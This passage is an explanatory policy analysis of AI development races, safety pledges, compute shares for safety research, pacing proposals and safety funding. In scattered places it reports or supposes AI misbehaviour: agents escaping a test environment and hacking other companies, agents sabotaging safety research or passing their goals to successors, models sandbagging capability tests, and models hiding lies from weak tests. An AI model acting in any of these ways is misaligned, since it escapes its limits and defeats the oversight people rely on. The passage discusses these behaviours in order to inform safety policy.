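This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose a safety level once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's ability only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to each other over time and punish a rival for breaking away. Developers release new AI systems every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to their situation, though it may not describe the last period before AGI, when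 there might be no time left to punish a rival.

Other models give less reason to expect fear of catastrophe to slow developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which a rational developer deploys AGI at an expected loss. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) similarly find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

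The models differ in what a firm loses by stopping and what it can protect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms earn profits until a disaster, so both have something to protect. In *Strategic Preemption*, the winner takes nearly everything, so a firm that holds back has little left to lose. Fear of disaster is therefore more likely to restrain developers if several companies can profit from AGI.

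Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner but don't always make a race more dangerous. With few firms, they can lower the risk, because each firm can invest more in safety as well as speed. Limits on compute could therefore increase the risk in a concentrated industry.

### An experiment with human players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in an AI development race. They recruited participants online, paired them, and analysed the choices of 338 people. Each participant played a company and chose Safe or Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more money that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20 percent chance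 of being the last.

The company that was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Participants who faced a maximum risk of 90 percent did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than those who faced 60 percent, and a separate test of risk attitude did not predict participants' choices.

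The clearest of the other patterns the researchers found was that participants responded to their rival's last move. When the two were level and the participant had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe move by the rival raised the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next by roughly 85 percent. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, a one-step lead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold for participants who had just chosen Unsafe.

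Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. The setback also fell only on the player who took the risk, whereas Gan's developers all suffer from one developer's catastrophe. But the results give some support to models in which restraint depends on what a rival has just done. Fernández Domingos and Han also found that participants were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it, so caution may spread too.

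### When a safety warning spurs a rival

A developer can speed up the race even by warning people about what its models can do. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it began helping defenders repair them. Rivals could infer from the announcement that Anthropic had built a model able to find such flaws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the announcement "fear-based marketing".

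*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that finds proof that its AI system is dangerous and decides whether to publish a warning. Defenders who read the warning can prevent some accidents, but a rival may conclude that it is falling behind and speed up. The most advanced developers have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

If lower accident risk is the developer's only reward for speaking, its warnings always reduce that risk in the model. It would not speak if it expected its rival's response to do more harm than the defenders could prevent. A subsidy or good publicity can change this by rewarding the developer for warnings that do more harm than good. The table gives Ding's worked example, which uses invented figures:

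| Reporting arrangement | Chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings, moderate reward | 61% | −0.02 |
| Public warnings, large reward | 100% | +0.08 |
| Moderate reward, with a confidential channel to defenders as well | 8% | −0.16 |

The confidential channel lets an advanced developer alert defenders without alerting its rival, so safety information can reach them with little effect on the pace of capability research. But there is little evidence that public warnings have sped up rivals. OpenAI expanded its cybersecurity access programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding says public records can't show whether the warning changed OpenAI's release schedule.

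### What developers did in 2026

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

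Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The world could then be less safe than if nobody had paused. In Gan's scenario, one developer's slowdown instead lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18 points, but that scenario assumes all developers are equally careful, while Anthropic's argument concerns less careful rivals. The argument's strength depends on how much more dangerous those rivals are, which the policy does not quantify.

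Competition was only one of the reasons Anthropic (2026) gave. It also said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements alone. The company kept a conditional version of its promise, under which it aims to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the strategy that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model and has the same weakness, because Anthropic can't easily see what its rivals are building internally.

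OpenAI's conduct shows that a developer can sometimes stop alone. Altman said OpenAI had to pause model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked into other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

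These decisions are evidence against the simple claim that no developer can risk any delay. They are weaker evidence against the race models, because shelving the release set OpenAI back by weeks, not years, and left it free to continue capability research. The company also had a commercial reason to hold back a badly behaved model. The models predict trouble when restraint is long and expensive, and employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement said competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone.

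Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of protection: internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The accord doesn't remove the competitive pressure on developers, because it is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development.

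In Gan's model, such an accord can make development safer but does not slow it. If the audits made safety research 25 percent more productive and developers kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the racing developers would raise their capability share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability would fall only to 66 percent. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about safety progress. In their model, when the safety threshold rises faster, firms can advance faster without danger and lose less by keeping to it, so they have more reason to hold back. Neither model covers how well the accord's audits will work.

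### Whether a careful leader raises standards

Some developers argue that competition can also improve safety. If a leading company adopts good safeguards and shows that they are affordable, customers, employees and governments may expect the same from its rivals. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

There is some evidence that one developer's policy can influence its rivals. Within a few months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. Some companies also introduced biological weapons filters like Anthropic's. According to GovAI, such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A company's voluntary policy can therefore help shape rules that bind its rivals, even those that would never have copied it.

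In a theoretical model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that commits to a slower and safer path leads its competitors to slow down as well, and every firm can end up better off. This works only if competitors believe the commitment, and Anthropic's reversal has probably made the next company's promise harder to believe.

Rivals have also copied only measures that barely slow them down. Anthropic says it could introduce its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at reasonable cost, and those are the ones others partly copied. Anthropic also hoped that danger thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act together, but this mostly didn't happen. Even California's law doesn't require developers to stop. So far, there is fairly good evidence that leading developers can spread inexpensive safeguards, but little sign that they can spread a costly slowdown.

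A careful company must also be near the frontier to have this influence, and getting there adds a competitor to the race. In Gan's scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four. The scenario treats all developers as identical, so these figures overstate the harm from a newcomer that is actually more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could make the race safer by encouraging private firms to be more careful. But a private company with the same intentions would have to stay cautious as its rivals pulled ahead, while still keeping its investors and customers.

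## How developers divide their own resources, and rules to change the split

Frontier developers disclose little about how much compute, staff and money they give to safety research. In one of the few published figures, Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research and development used 70 percent of the company's compute, safety work used about 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent in Gan's reference case.

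In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend far more, at least a third of their AI research budgets, on safety and ethical use. If that third were measured in compute, Anthropic would have to raise its share more than fivefold. But according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic points out that safety research often needs much less compute than training a frontier model. When a researcher spends a month designing a test for lying, for example, most of the expense is salary because the work uses very little compute.

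Outsiders can hardly check such figures. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, American federal and state law barely requires companies to publish information such as compute breakdowns. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes outside estimates of the compute that five leading developers use for research and for running models, but its "research" category includes both safety and capability work. Anthropic's figure covers a single week, and a large training run could have made the next week's figure quite different.

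Companies can also disagree about what counts as safety spending. In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute needs, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. At that rate, monitoring uses 20 units of compute for every 100 units of monitored work, or a sixth of the total. A company that counted monitoring would appear to spend far more on safety than one that counted only research.

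### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that about six people familiar with the team all said it never received anything close to that.

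OpenAI's leaders reset compute budgets every quarter. They repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, including spare capacity between budgets. The team published some research, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then dissolved the team, which had about 25 people left. Tech Brew relays a 2026 *New Yorker* report that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware.

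Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or almost nothing until the last year. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 10 percent of the total after one year and 1.25 percent after four.

The team's share also depended heavily on Sutskever, who, according to Kahn's sources, was the only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. In November 2023 he voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Five sources said the compute shortage got worse after that, while another said it had existed from the start.

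In the Office of Senator Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), five senators asked whether the company would honour its pledge of compute for safety and, if not, what percentage it was giving. OpenAI answered that it would keep its promise "over multiple years" and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). The original announcement partly supports that reading, since it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute. The pledge's four-year period ends in July 2027, so OpenAI could still say it will deliver the compute late in that period, three years after it dissolved the team set up to lead the work.

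### When AI systems do the research

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026. The figure was below 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

To make the estimate, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to 凤凰网. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how far AI had taken them over. The estimate therefore relies on Anthropic's models to judge their own contribution. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators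 work inside it and check such figures.

As agents take over more of the work, steering research depends more on how compute is allocated. A manager who wants a scientist to move from capability research to safety has to persuade them, and the scientist can refuse or leave. An agent normally does the task it is given. A company could therefore move much of its research to safety within days, without hiring or retraining anyone. It could move research away from safety just as quickly, and fewer people would be in a position to object.

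Whether extra compute would produce as much progress in safety as in capabilities depends on how well agents can do safety research. In one encouraging result reported by IFP, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. But the models could measure their progress on that problem, and IFP warns that gains on tasks with checkable answers may not carry over to tasks without them.

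Capability researchers usually have a score to improve, such as the speed of a training run or the result on a benchmark. Some safety researchers do too, and agents can probably take over much of the work of running tests and building monitors. Other safety researchers study whether a good score is evidence of safe behaviour, because a model that has learned to hide its lies will also do well on a poor test for lying.

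The agents doing the research may be unreliable in the same way as the models they study. A misaligned agent could sabotage a safety project or train the next model to share its goals. People therefore have to check the most important results, and their time is limited. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. If human checking is the bottleneck, giving safety research four times the compute will produce much less than four times the results.

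### Four ways to pace development

Several groups want the government to set the division of compute. They call this pacing, which means deliberately controlling how fast the most capable AI systems advance, and more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers have asked the American government to prepare for it. The AI Futures Project describes four options in *How to pace the US frontier*:

| Option | Who checks | How a company could game it | Main cost |
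|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause | Auditors who confirm that all compute serves customers | Produce training data early and use it after the pause | Safety research that needs chips stops too |
| At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | Auditors with extensive access inside the company | Have a customer generate training data and send it back | Only 5% is left for capability research |
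| Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors who examine what the models are doing | Disguise research as other work | Researchers lose their best tools |
| A monthly ceiling on risk | Several independent risk assessors | Press the assessors for low estimates | Long preparation, and reliance on their judgment |

The project would start with the simplest option and work towards the harder ones, choosing either the minimum shares or the rule about older models. It regards a pause as a stopgap that the government could impose almost immediately. Staff could still make existing models run more efficiently during the pause, so the same chips would do more work when training resumed.

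Companies keep most of their revenue under the minimum shares because most of their chips serve customers. In Gan's main scenario, the compute for safety comes from the share that serves customers, and the pace of progress doesn't change. The AI Futures Project takes it from capability research instead, because it wants to slow that research. It assumes that some of the safety work also advances capabilities, so the 5 percent left for capability research would have the effect of 10 percent. By Gan's square-root rule, a company that had been using 50 percent for capability research would then advance at about 45 percent of its former pace.

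To keep the customers' share from contributing to capability research, the project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations. The government would also measure capabilities and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests, but according to the project, auditors could catch this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appears.

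Auditors would also need a reliable count of the chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job with its user, chip type and running time. Companies would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those they had not classed as capability work. Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too easy to cheat, but they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with further measures. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it exceeds the entire 5 percent that the AI Futures Project leaves for capability research. The error would matter less under Dean and Larsen's own illustrative split, which leaves 20 percent.

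### Publishing safety research instead of classifying it

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the AI Futures Project proposes that auditors mainly check whether a company publishes the code and results of everything it runs on the chips set aside for safety. A company that used those chips to improve its models would fund the work alone, and all its competitors would benefit from it too.

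Requiring a company to publish its experiments can make its safety research less useful. The company will avoid using the code and algorithms behind its best models, so its safety researchers would study substitutes, and their findings might not apply to the models people use. The project would allow exceptions for code that reveals a model's design and let auditors approve other redactions. But someone would again have to judge whether each hidden part advances capabilities.

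Publishing safety research also gives every developer, including those in China, any capability gains that come from it. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. It would raise the minimum to 25 percent only once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress. The first step might hardly slow a company like Anthropic, because it may already spend close to 5 percent on safety, but it would make the company publish much more.

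A company could also meet the requirement with large, uninteresting experiments. Anthropic has said that safety work often needs little compute, so 25 percent may be more than its safety researchers can use well. The project would let companies donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits, which would help if those groups had enough good research to use it on.

Another approach is to limit capability research directly and count every doubtful case as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, prefer to err in this direction because work wrongly counted as safety can speed up AI progress. They note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave no compute for safety. Dean and Larsen count any work that helps capabilities at all, even if it also improves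 safety. Their rule would probably count training on human feedback as capability research, so companies would have less reason to relabel it as safety work. But companies could also do less work on safety methods that improve the product.

### Older models and risk ceilings

The rule about older models limits the speed-up that comes from using AI to do AI research. A nine-month wait slows progress a great deal if today's best model can make its successor much better within weeks, but it has little effect if AI adds little to research. People who doubt that AI will soon transform research could therefore accept the rule more easily than a fixed limit on compute.

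It would also let the public use each model before the company could use it for research, giving outsiders time to find its faults. The delay would postpone any opportunity for a new model to sabotage research or influence the training of its successor. But safety research would also have to rely on older models unless regulators exempted it, and an exemption would require auditors to separate safety from capability work again.

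The AI Futures Project considers a ceiling on risk the best option if assessors can estimate the risk well. Each assessor would have the same access as an employee and estimate the chance that the company's work in the coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. Under a ceiling, a company could advance faster by making its systems safer, and rivals could gain by agreeing to use a safer but less efficient design. Fixed compute shares don't create either incentive. They also add most of the extra time while models are still weak, whereas the project would prefer to slow down late in the takeoff period.

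The project suggests, as an example, an average risk of about 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months, so a longer takeoff would need a lower monthly ceiling to be as safe. For comparison, the American aviation regulator permits at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Aviation engineers can learn from past crashes, but these assessors would have to predict an event that has never happened. The evaluation group METR already assesses frontier developers with their cooperation, but its report on them contains no numerical estimate of the risk.

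### Conditional pacing and *AI 2040*

IFP would pace development only if it became dangerous in specified ways. Under its plan, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would work with companies and outside experts to define thresholds for automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, building new applications, researching safety or strengthening society's defences. IFP argues that even then, AI could progress much faster than it does today. It does not think present conditions justify such a shift. It wants companies to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute, but opposes a law that would force them to.

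This approach has little downside if automated research turns out to be slow or harmless, but the government may recognise the threshold too late. IFP itself asks how long policymakers would have to act if progress stays exponential. The AI Futures Project would start slowing development aggressively around the time AI can fully automate coding, but it wants companies to test a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent now. It warns that if they wait, people might not agree that AI has reached that milestone until it has passed more dangerous ones.

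ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, proposes a trigger that is easier to recognise. Companies would give safety 25 percent of their compute by the time models reach 205 points on Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The percentage comes from the share of building costs that nuclear plants often spend on safety, which is weak evidence of what AI safety research needs.

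The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies pacing internationally. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, as a recommendation rather than a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the main steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and find an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can inspect, then raise a shared limit on capabilities. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people and use those systems to work on alignment.

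The plan requires publication of all new AI research, while the domestic proposal covers only the safety share. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's director, explained on a Lawfare podcast that data centres serving customers would keep their users' activity private. The chips in these centres would have slow connections, making them very inefficient for training. Research would happen in other data centres, where the whole world could see how companies trained each model. Outside scientists could then spot dangerous work that a small regulator might miss. The project wouldn't ask the United States to publish all its research alone, because the United States would then give up its secrets without getting China's.

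Companies would also keep accumulating chips during a long agreement, so the race would resume at a much greater speed if the agreement collapsed. Kokotajlo estimates that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. The plan therefore gives the United States and China switches that can destroy the new data centres. Kokotajlo's low-tech alternative is for the United States to build its data centres in Mongolia and China to build in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them.

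The plan is also meant to avoid waiting too long. Arms control treaties often collapse, and a hidden 1.5 percent of the chips might be enough to produce a dangerous system after a decade or more. Better algorithms could eventually let people train such a system on equipment too small to find. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique posted on a discussion forum, argues that the plan has no actual decision procedures. Inspections can show both governments what is happening in the data centres, but they don't settle who decides when to raise the limit if the governments disagree. Kokotajlo puts the chance of something like the plan happening at 18 percent.

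### China, state power and lost benefits

Critics of domestic pacing say it would let China win. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers learn much from American models and algorithms, so their progress would slow too. American companies are also poorly protected against foreign spies, so if they race, China could steal powerful models soon after they are finished. If China came close to taking the lead, the United States could speed up again.

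This reply supports a short delay at most. It depends on an uncertain estimate of China's progress, and a government would need good intelligence to know when to speed up. IFP accepts that purely domestic rules could put American companies at a disadvantage. It would extend the American lead with tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, and develop technology for checking compliance with an international agreement. Kokotajlo now regrets that *AI 2040* has almost no serious domestic regulation before the deal. He thinks China would be more likely to agree if the United States had already started regulating.

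A government could also use pacing rules to punish companies it dislikes or to gain control of AI itself. Monthly risk ceilings are most open to this abuse, because nobody can easily prove that an assessor was biased. Compute shares apply equally to every company and leave less to judgment. Publication would help too, since outsiders could see whether the government had punished one company and spared another for similar work. Audits can also expose customers' data through logs and network monitors, so the AI Futures Project suggests using AI auditors whose memories people can erase afterwards. *AI 2040* would still put nearly all the world's AI chips under the joint control of two governments, so its safeguards against state power would have to work far better than those of a domestic rule.

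The harm from delay may be even harder to judge. IFP warns that slower AI progress could postpone new medicines and economic growth. Advocates answer that more compute for customers would spread the benefits of existing models. Semafor's Reed thinks current models could support years of innovation even if frontier development stopped. In *AI 2040*, AI still cures diseases in the 2030s, and the economy grows so fast that governments try to limit growth to one doubling a year.

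That answer assumes that AI would otherwise become superhuman within a few years. Astral Codex Ten's author concedes that his whole argument is wrong if AI is on course to produce only some useful inventions in the 2040s. In that case, a fixed 5 percent share for capability research would sacrifice real benefits to prevent a danger that was never close. The rule about older models and IFP's conditional plan would sacrifice much less, because both would have little effect unless automated research becomes fast.

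## How outside funding moves researchers

Charities and public agencies can use grants to try to steer AI research without waiting for a new law, whereas a rule on compute shares needs a government to enforce it. But researchers are free to turn a grant down, and AI companies can offer them far more than donors can.

### What a grant pays for

Some grants pay experienced researchers to change topic. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, including work by people moving into safety from other fields. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest funder of AI safety.

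Other grants train newcomers. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide, credits grant-funded programmes such as the MATS fellowship with making the field's growth possible. Many of the people governments hired for their AI safety institutes had gained their experience in grant-funded fellowships or research programmes. The guide discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so 80,000 Hours is not a neutral judge of this.

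Researchers outside the companies often need compute as well. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits on the AI company's training service for safety work on open-weight models. One suggested project is a small test of differential technological development. Researchers would train a model in defensive computer-security skills, then measure how much the training helps defenders and how much it helps attackers.

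A donor can also create an institution. Luke Muehlhauser, who helped to extend Bostrom's principle from technologies to ideas, is now a managing director at Coefficient. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026), he describes how his team identifies a gap in the field, looks for a founder and helps to start an organisation that fills it. His list of missing projects included a credible scorecard of AI companies.

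Grants probably make a topic more respectable too. A young researcher may find it easier to justify alignment work to a sceptical department if a government is paying for it. This effect is hard to separate from the others, because the same grant pays the researcher's salary.

Grant terms can influence how researchers work. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) offered a representative sample of American academics hypothetical grants with randomly chosen features. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not other researchers, more willing to take risks. Both longer grants and larger ones made researchers care less about speed, which suggests that scientists race one another partly for money. A donor who wants careful safety research may therefore do better with a few long grants than with many short ones, although people don't always do what they say they would in a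 survey.

### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The best evidence on paying scientists to switch topics comes from medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, sometimes calls for projects on a narrow topic, such as childhood brain tumours, and sets aside $2 million to $3 million for them. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used several hundred of these calls to estimate how much money scientists want in return for switching.

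He first had to measure how far each call was from a scientist's earlier work. As Myers explains in the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, he used an existing algorithm that compares the topics in two documents, a and b:

similarity of a and b = Σⱼ wⱼ,ₐ × wⱼ,ᵦ, where wⱼ,ₓ = λⱼ,ₓ × √(1/fⱼ)

Here λⱼ,ₓ rises with the number of times topic j appears in document x, and fⱼ is how common the topic is across all documents. Shared topics add more similarity when they are rare. Other things being equal, a shared topic found in 1 in 10,000 documents adds a hundred times as much as one found in 1 in 100.

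Myers then looked at which scientists applied to which calls. If scientists apply to distant calls only when the award is large, their choices show how much money makes up for the distance. His model also accounts for competition. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) reports that scientists treated one extra competitor like a loss of about $80,000 from the award.

A funder had to offer about four times as much money to move a scientist's next project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an early draft of Myers's paper, which put the extra cost at $1 million a year and called the change "a qualitatively small difference". Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be an unusually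 close next project. A monkey trial of a DNA vaccine against a relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that a scientist would want about $4 million to make a 30 percent change in their research, more than any common NIH grant provides. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) compares the influence of money with that of familiarity. Scientists whose past work was in the top percentile of similarity to a funding call were far more likely to apply, and the effect was roughly 100 times larger than at the 80th percentile.

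Myers also checked whether the grants changed what people studied. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers (16 to 24 percent more in the early draft), and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four or five years. In the published paper, targeted calls look like somewhat better value for money, because they may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra cost.

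These prices don't carry over directly to AI. Part of the cost in medicine is equipment, and single instruments often cost more than $100,000, while an AI researcher can study deception on the same chips they used to study reasoning. On the other hand, someone who leaves a frontier developer may give up a lot of pay. A funder will probably still get more for its money from people whose work is already close to safety, or from students who have not yet specialised, than from people with long careers in something else. The fading matters less to a donor who expects AGI within five years.

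### Perceptrons, Lighthill and CIFAR

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, with money from the US Navy, built the perceptron, a machine that learned to recognise simple patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, which proved that simple perceptrons have severe limits. The best-known example is that a single unit can't be made to respond only when exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit responds if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold θ, where each x is 1 if that input is on and 0 if it is off, and each w is the strength of that input's connection. Each input alone must be enough, so w₁ and w₂ must both exceed θ. The unit must not respond when both inputs are off, so θ can't be negative. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds θ, and the unit wrongly responds when both inputs are on. A second layer of units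 solves the problem, but researchers had no good way to train one at the time.

Neural networks, the family to which perceptrons belong, went out of fashion for more than a decade. Money was already drawing researchers away before the proof appeared, although people often say that the book ended the field's funding. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of those involved, reported in the 1990s that several leading groups had begun to leave the subject in the mid-1960s. One of them, at the Stanford Research Institute, turned to a robot that reasoned with symbols, which the Pentagon's research agency was willing to pay for. The book then gave funders a good reason not to return, and Papert later acknowledged that he and Minsky had been motivated partly by a belief that research money was being wasted on neural networks.

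In Britain, money was more clearly the cause. In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for the Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's university research. He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but little in the robot research meant to connect the two. He wrote that no part of the field had made the impact its researchers had promised. The council cut its support, and large-scale public funding returned only with the Alvey computing programme in 1983. The decline also had other causes. The leading group, at Edinburgh, had already split over disputes, and American military funders were losing patience with AI for their own reasons. But British researchers had few other places to apply for funding, so one council's decision could shrink the whole field.

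Geoffrey Hinton took his doctorate at Edinburgh in those years, then left for the United States. He moved to Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). In 2004, when most AI researchers had again lost interest in neural networks, CIFAR gave him a programme worth a few hundred thousand dollars a year. It mainly paid for a scattered group of researchers, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, to meet and exchange ideas. In 2012 Hinton and two students, including Ilya Sutskever, won a major image-recognition contest with a neural network. Its error rate was about 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up, and technology companies soon adopted the method.

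CIFAR's money helped keep a small community together through years when its members had trouble publishing. It didn't pay for the graphics chips, which manufacturers had developed for video games, or for the 1.2 million labelled photographs that another university group had collected. A Swiss team outside the programme had won image-recognition contests in 2011 with similar networks on similar chips. Neural networks would therefore probably have succeeded without CIFAR, although perhaps later and with fewer people trained to use them.

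Safety funders can take some encouragement from this case, because a very small grant for an unpopular subject may have had a large effect. But CIFAR couldn't control where the work led. The programme strengthened the line of research behind today's most capable models, whose dangers Hinton and Bengio now warn about.

### Safety funding from 2015 to 2026

The first large grant round for AI safety came in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, mostly from a donation by Elon Musk. Donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours, and Coefficient alone gave more than $400 million in 2025. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the largest charitable funders:

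| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |

Including several smaller funds, the total is about $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. Many of these figures are guesses from public information. For example, the Longview figure for 2026 is double the figure for the first half of the year. Some money is also counted twice because funders give to one another.

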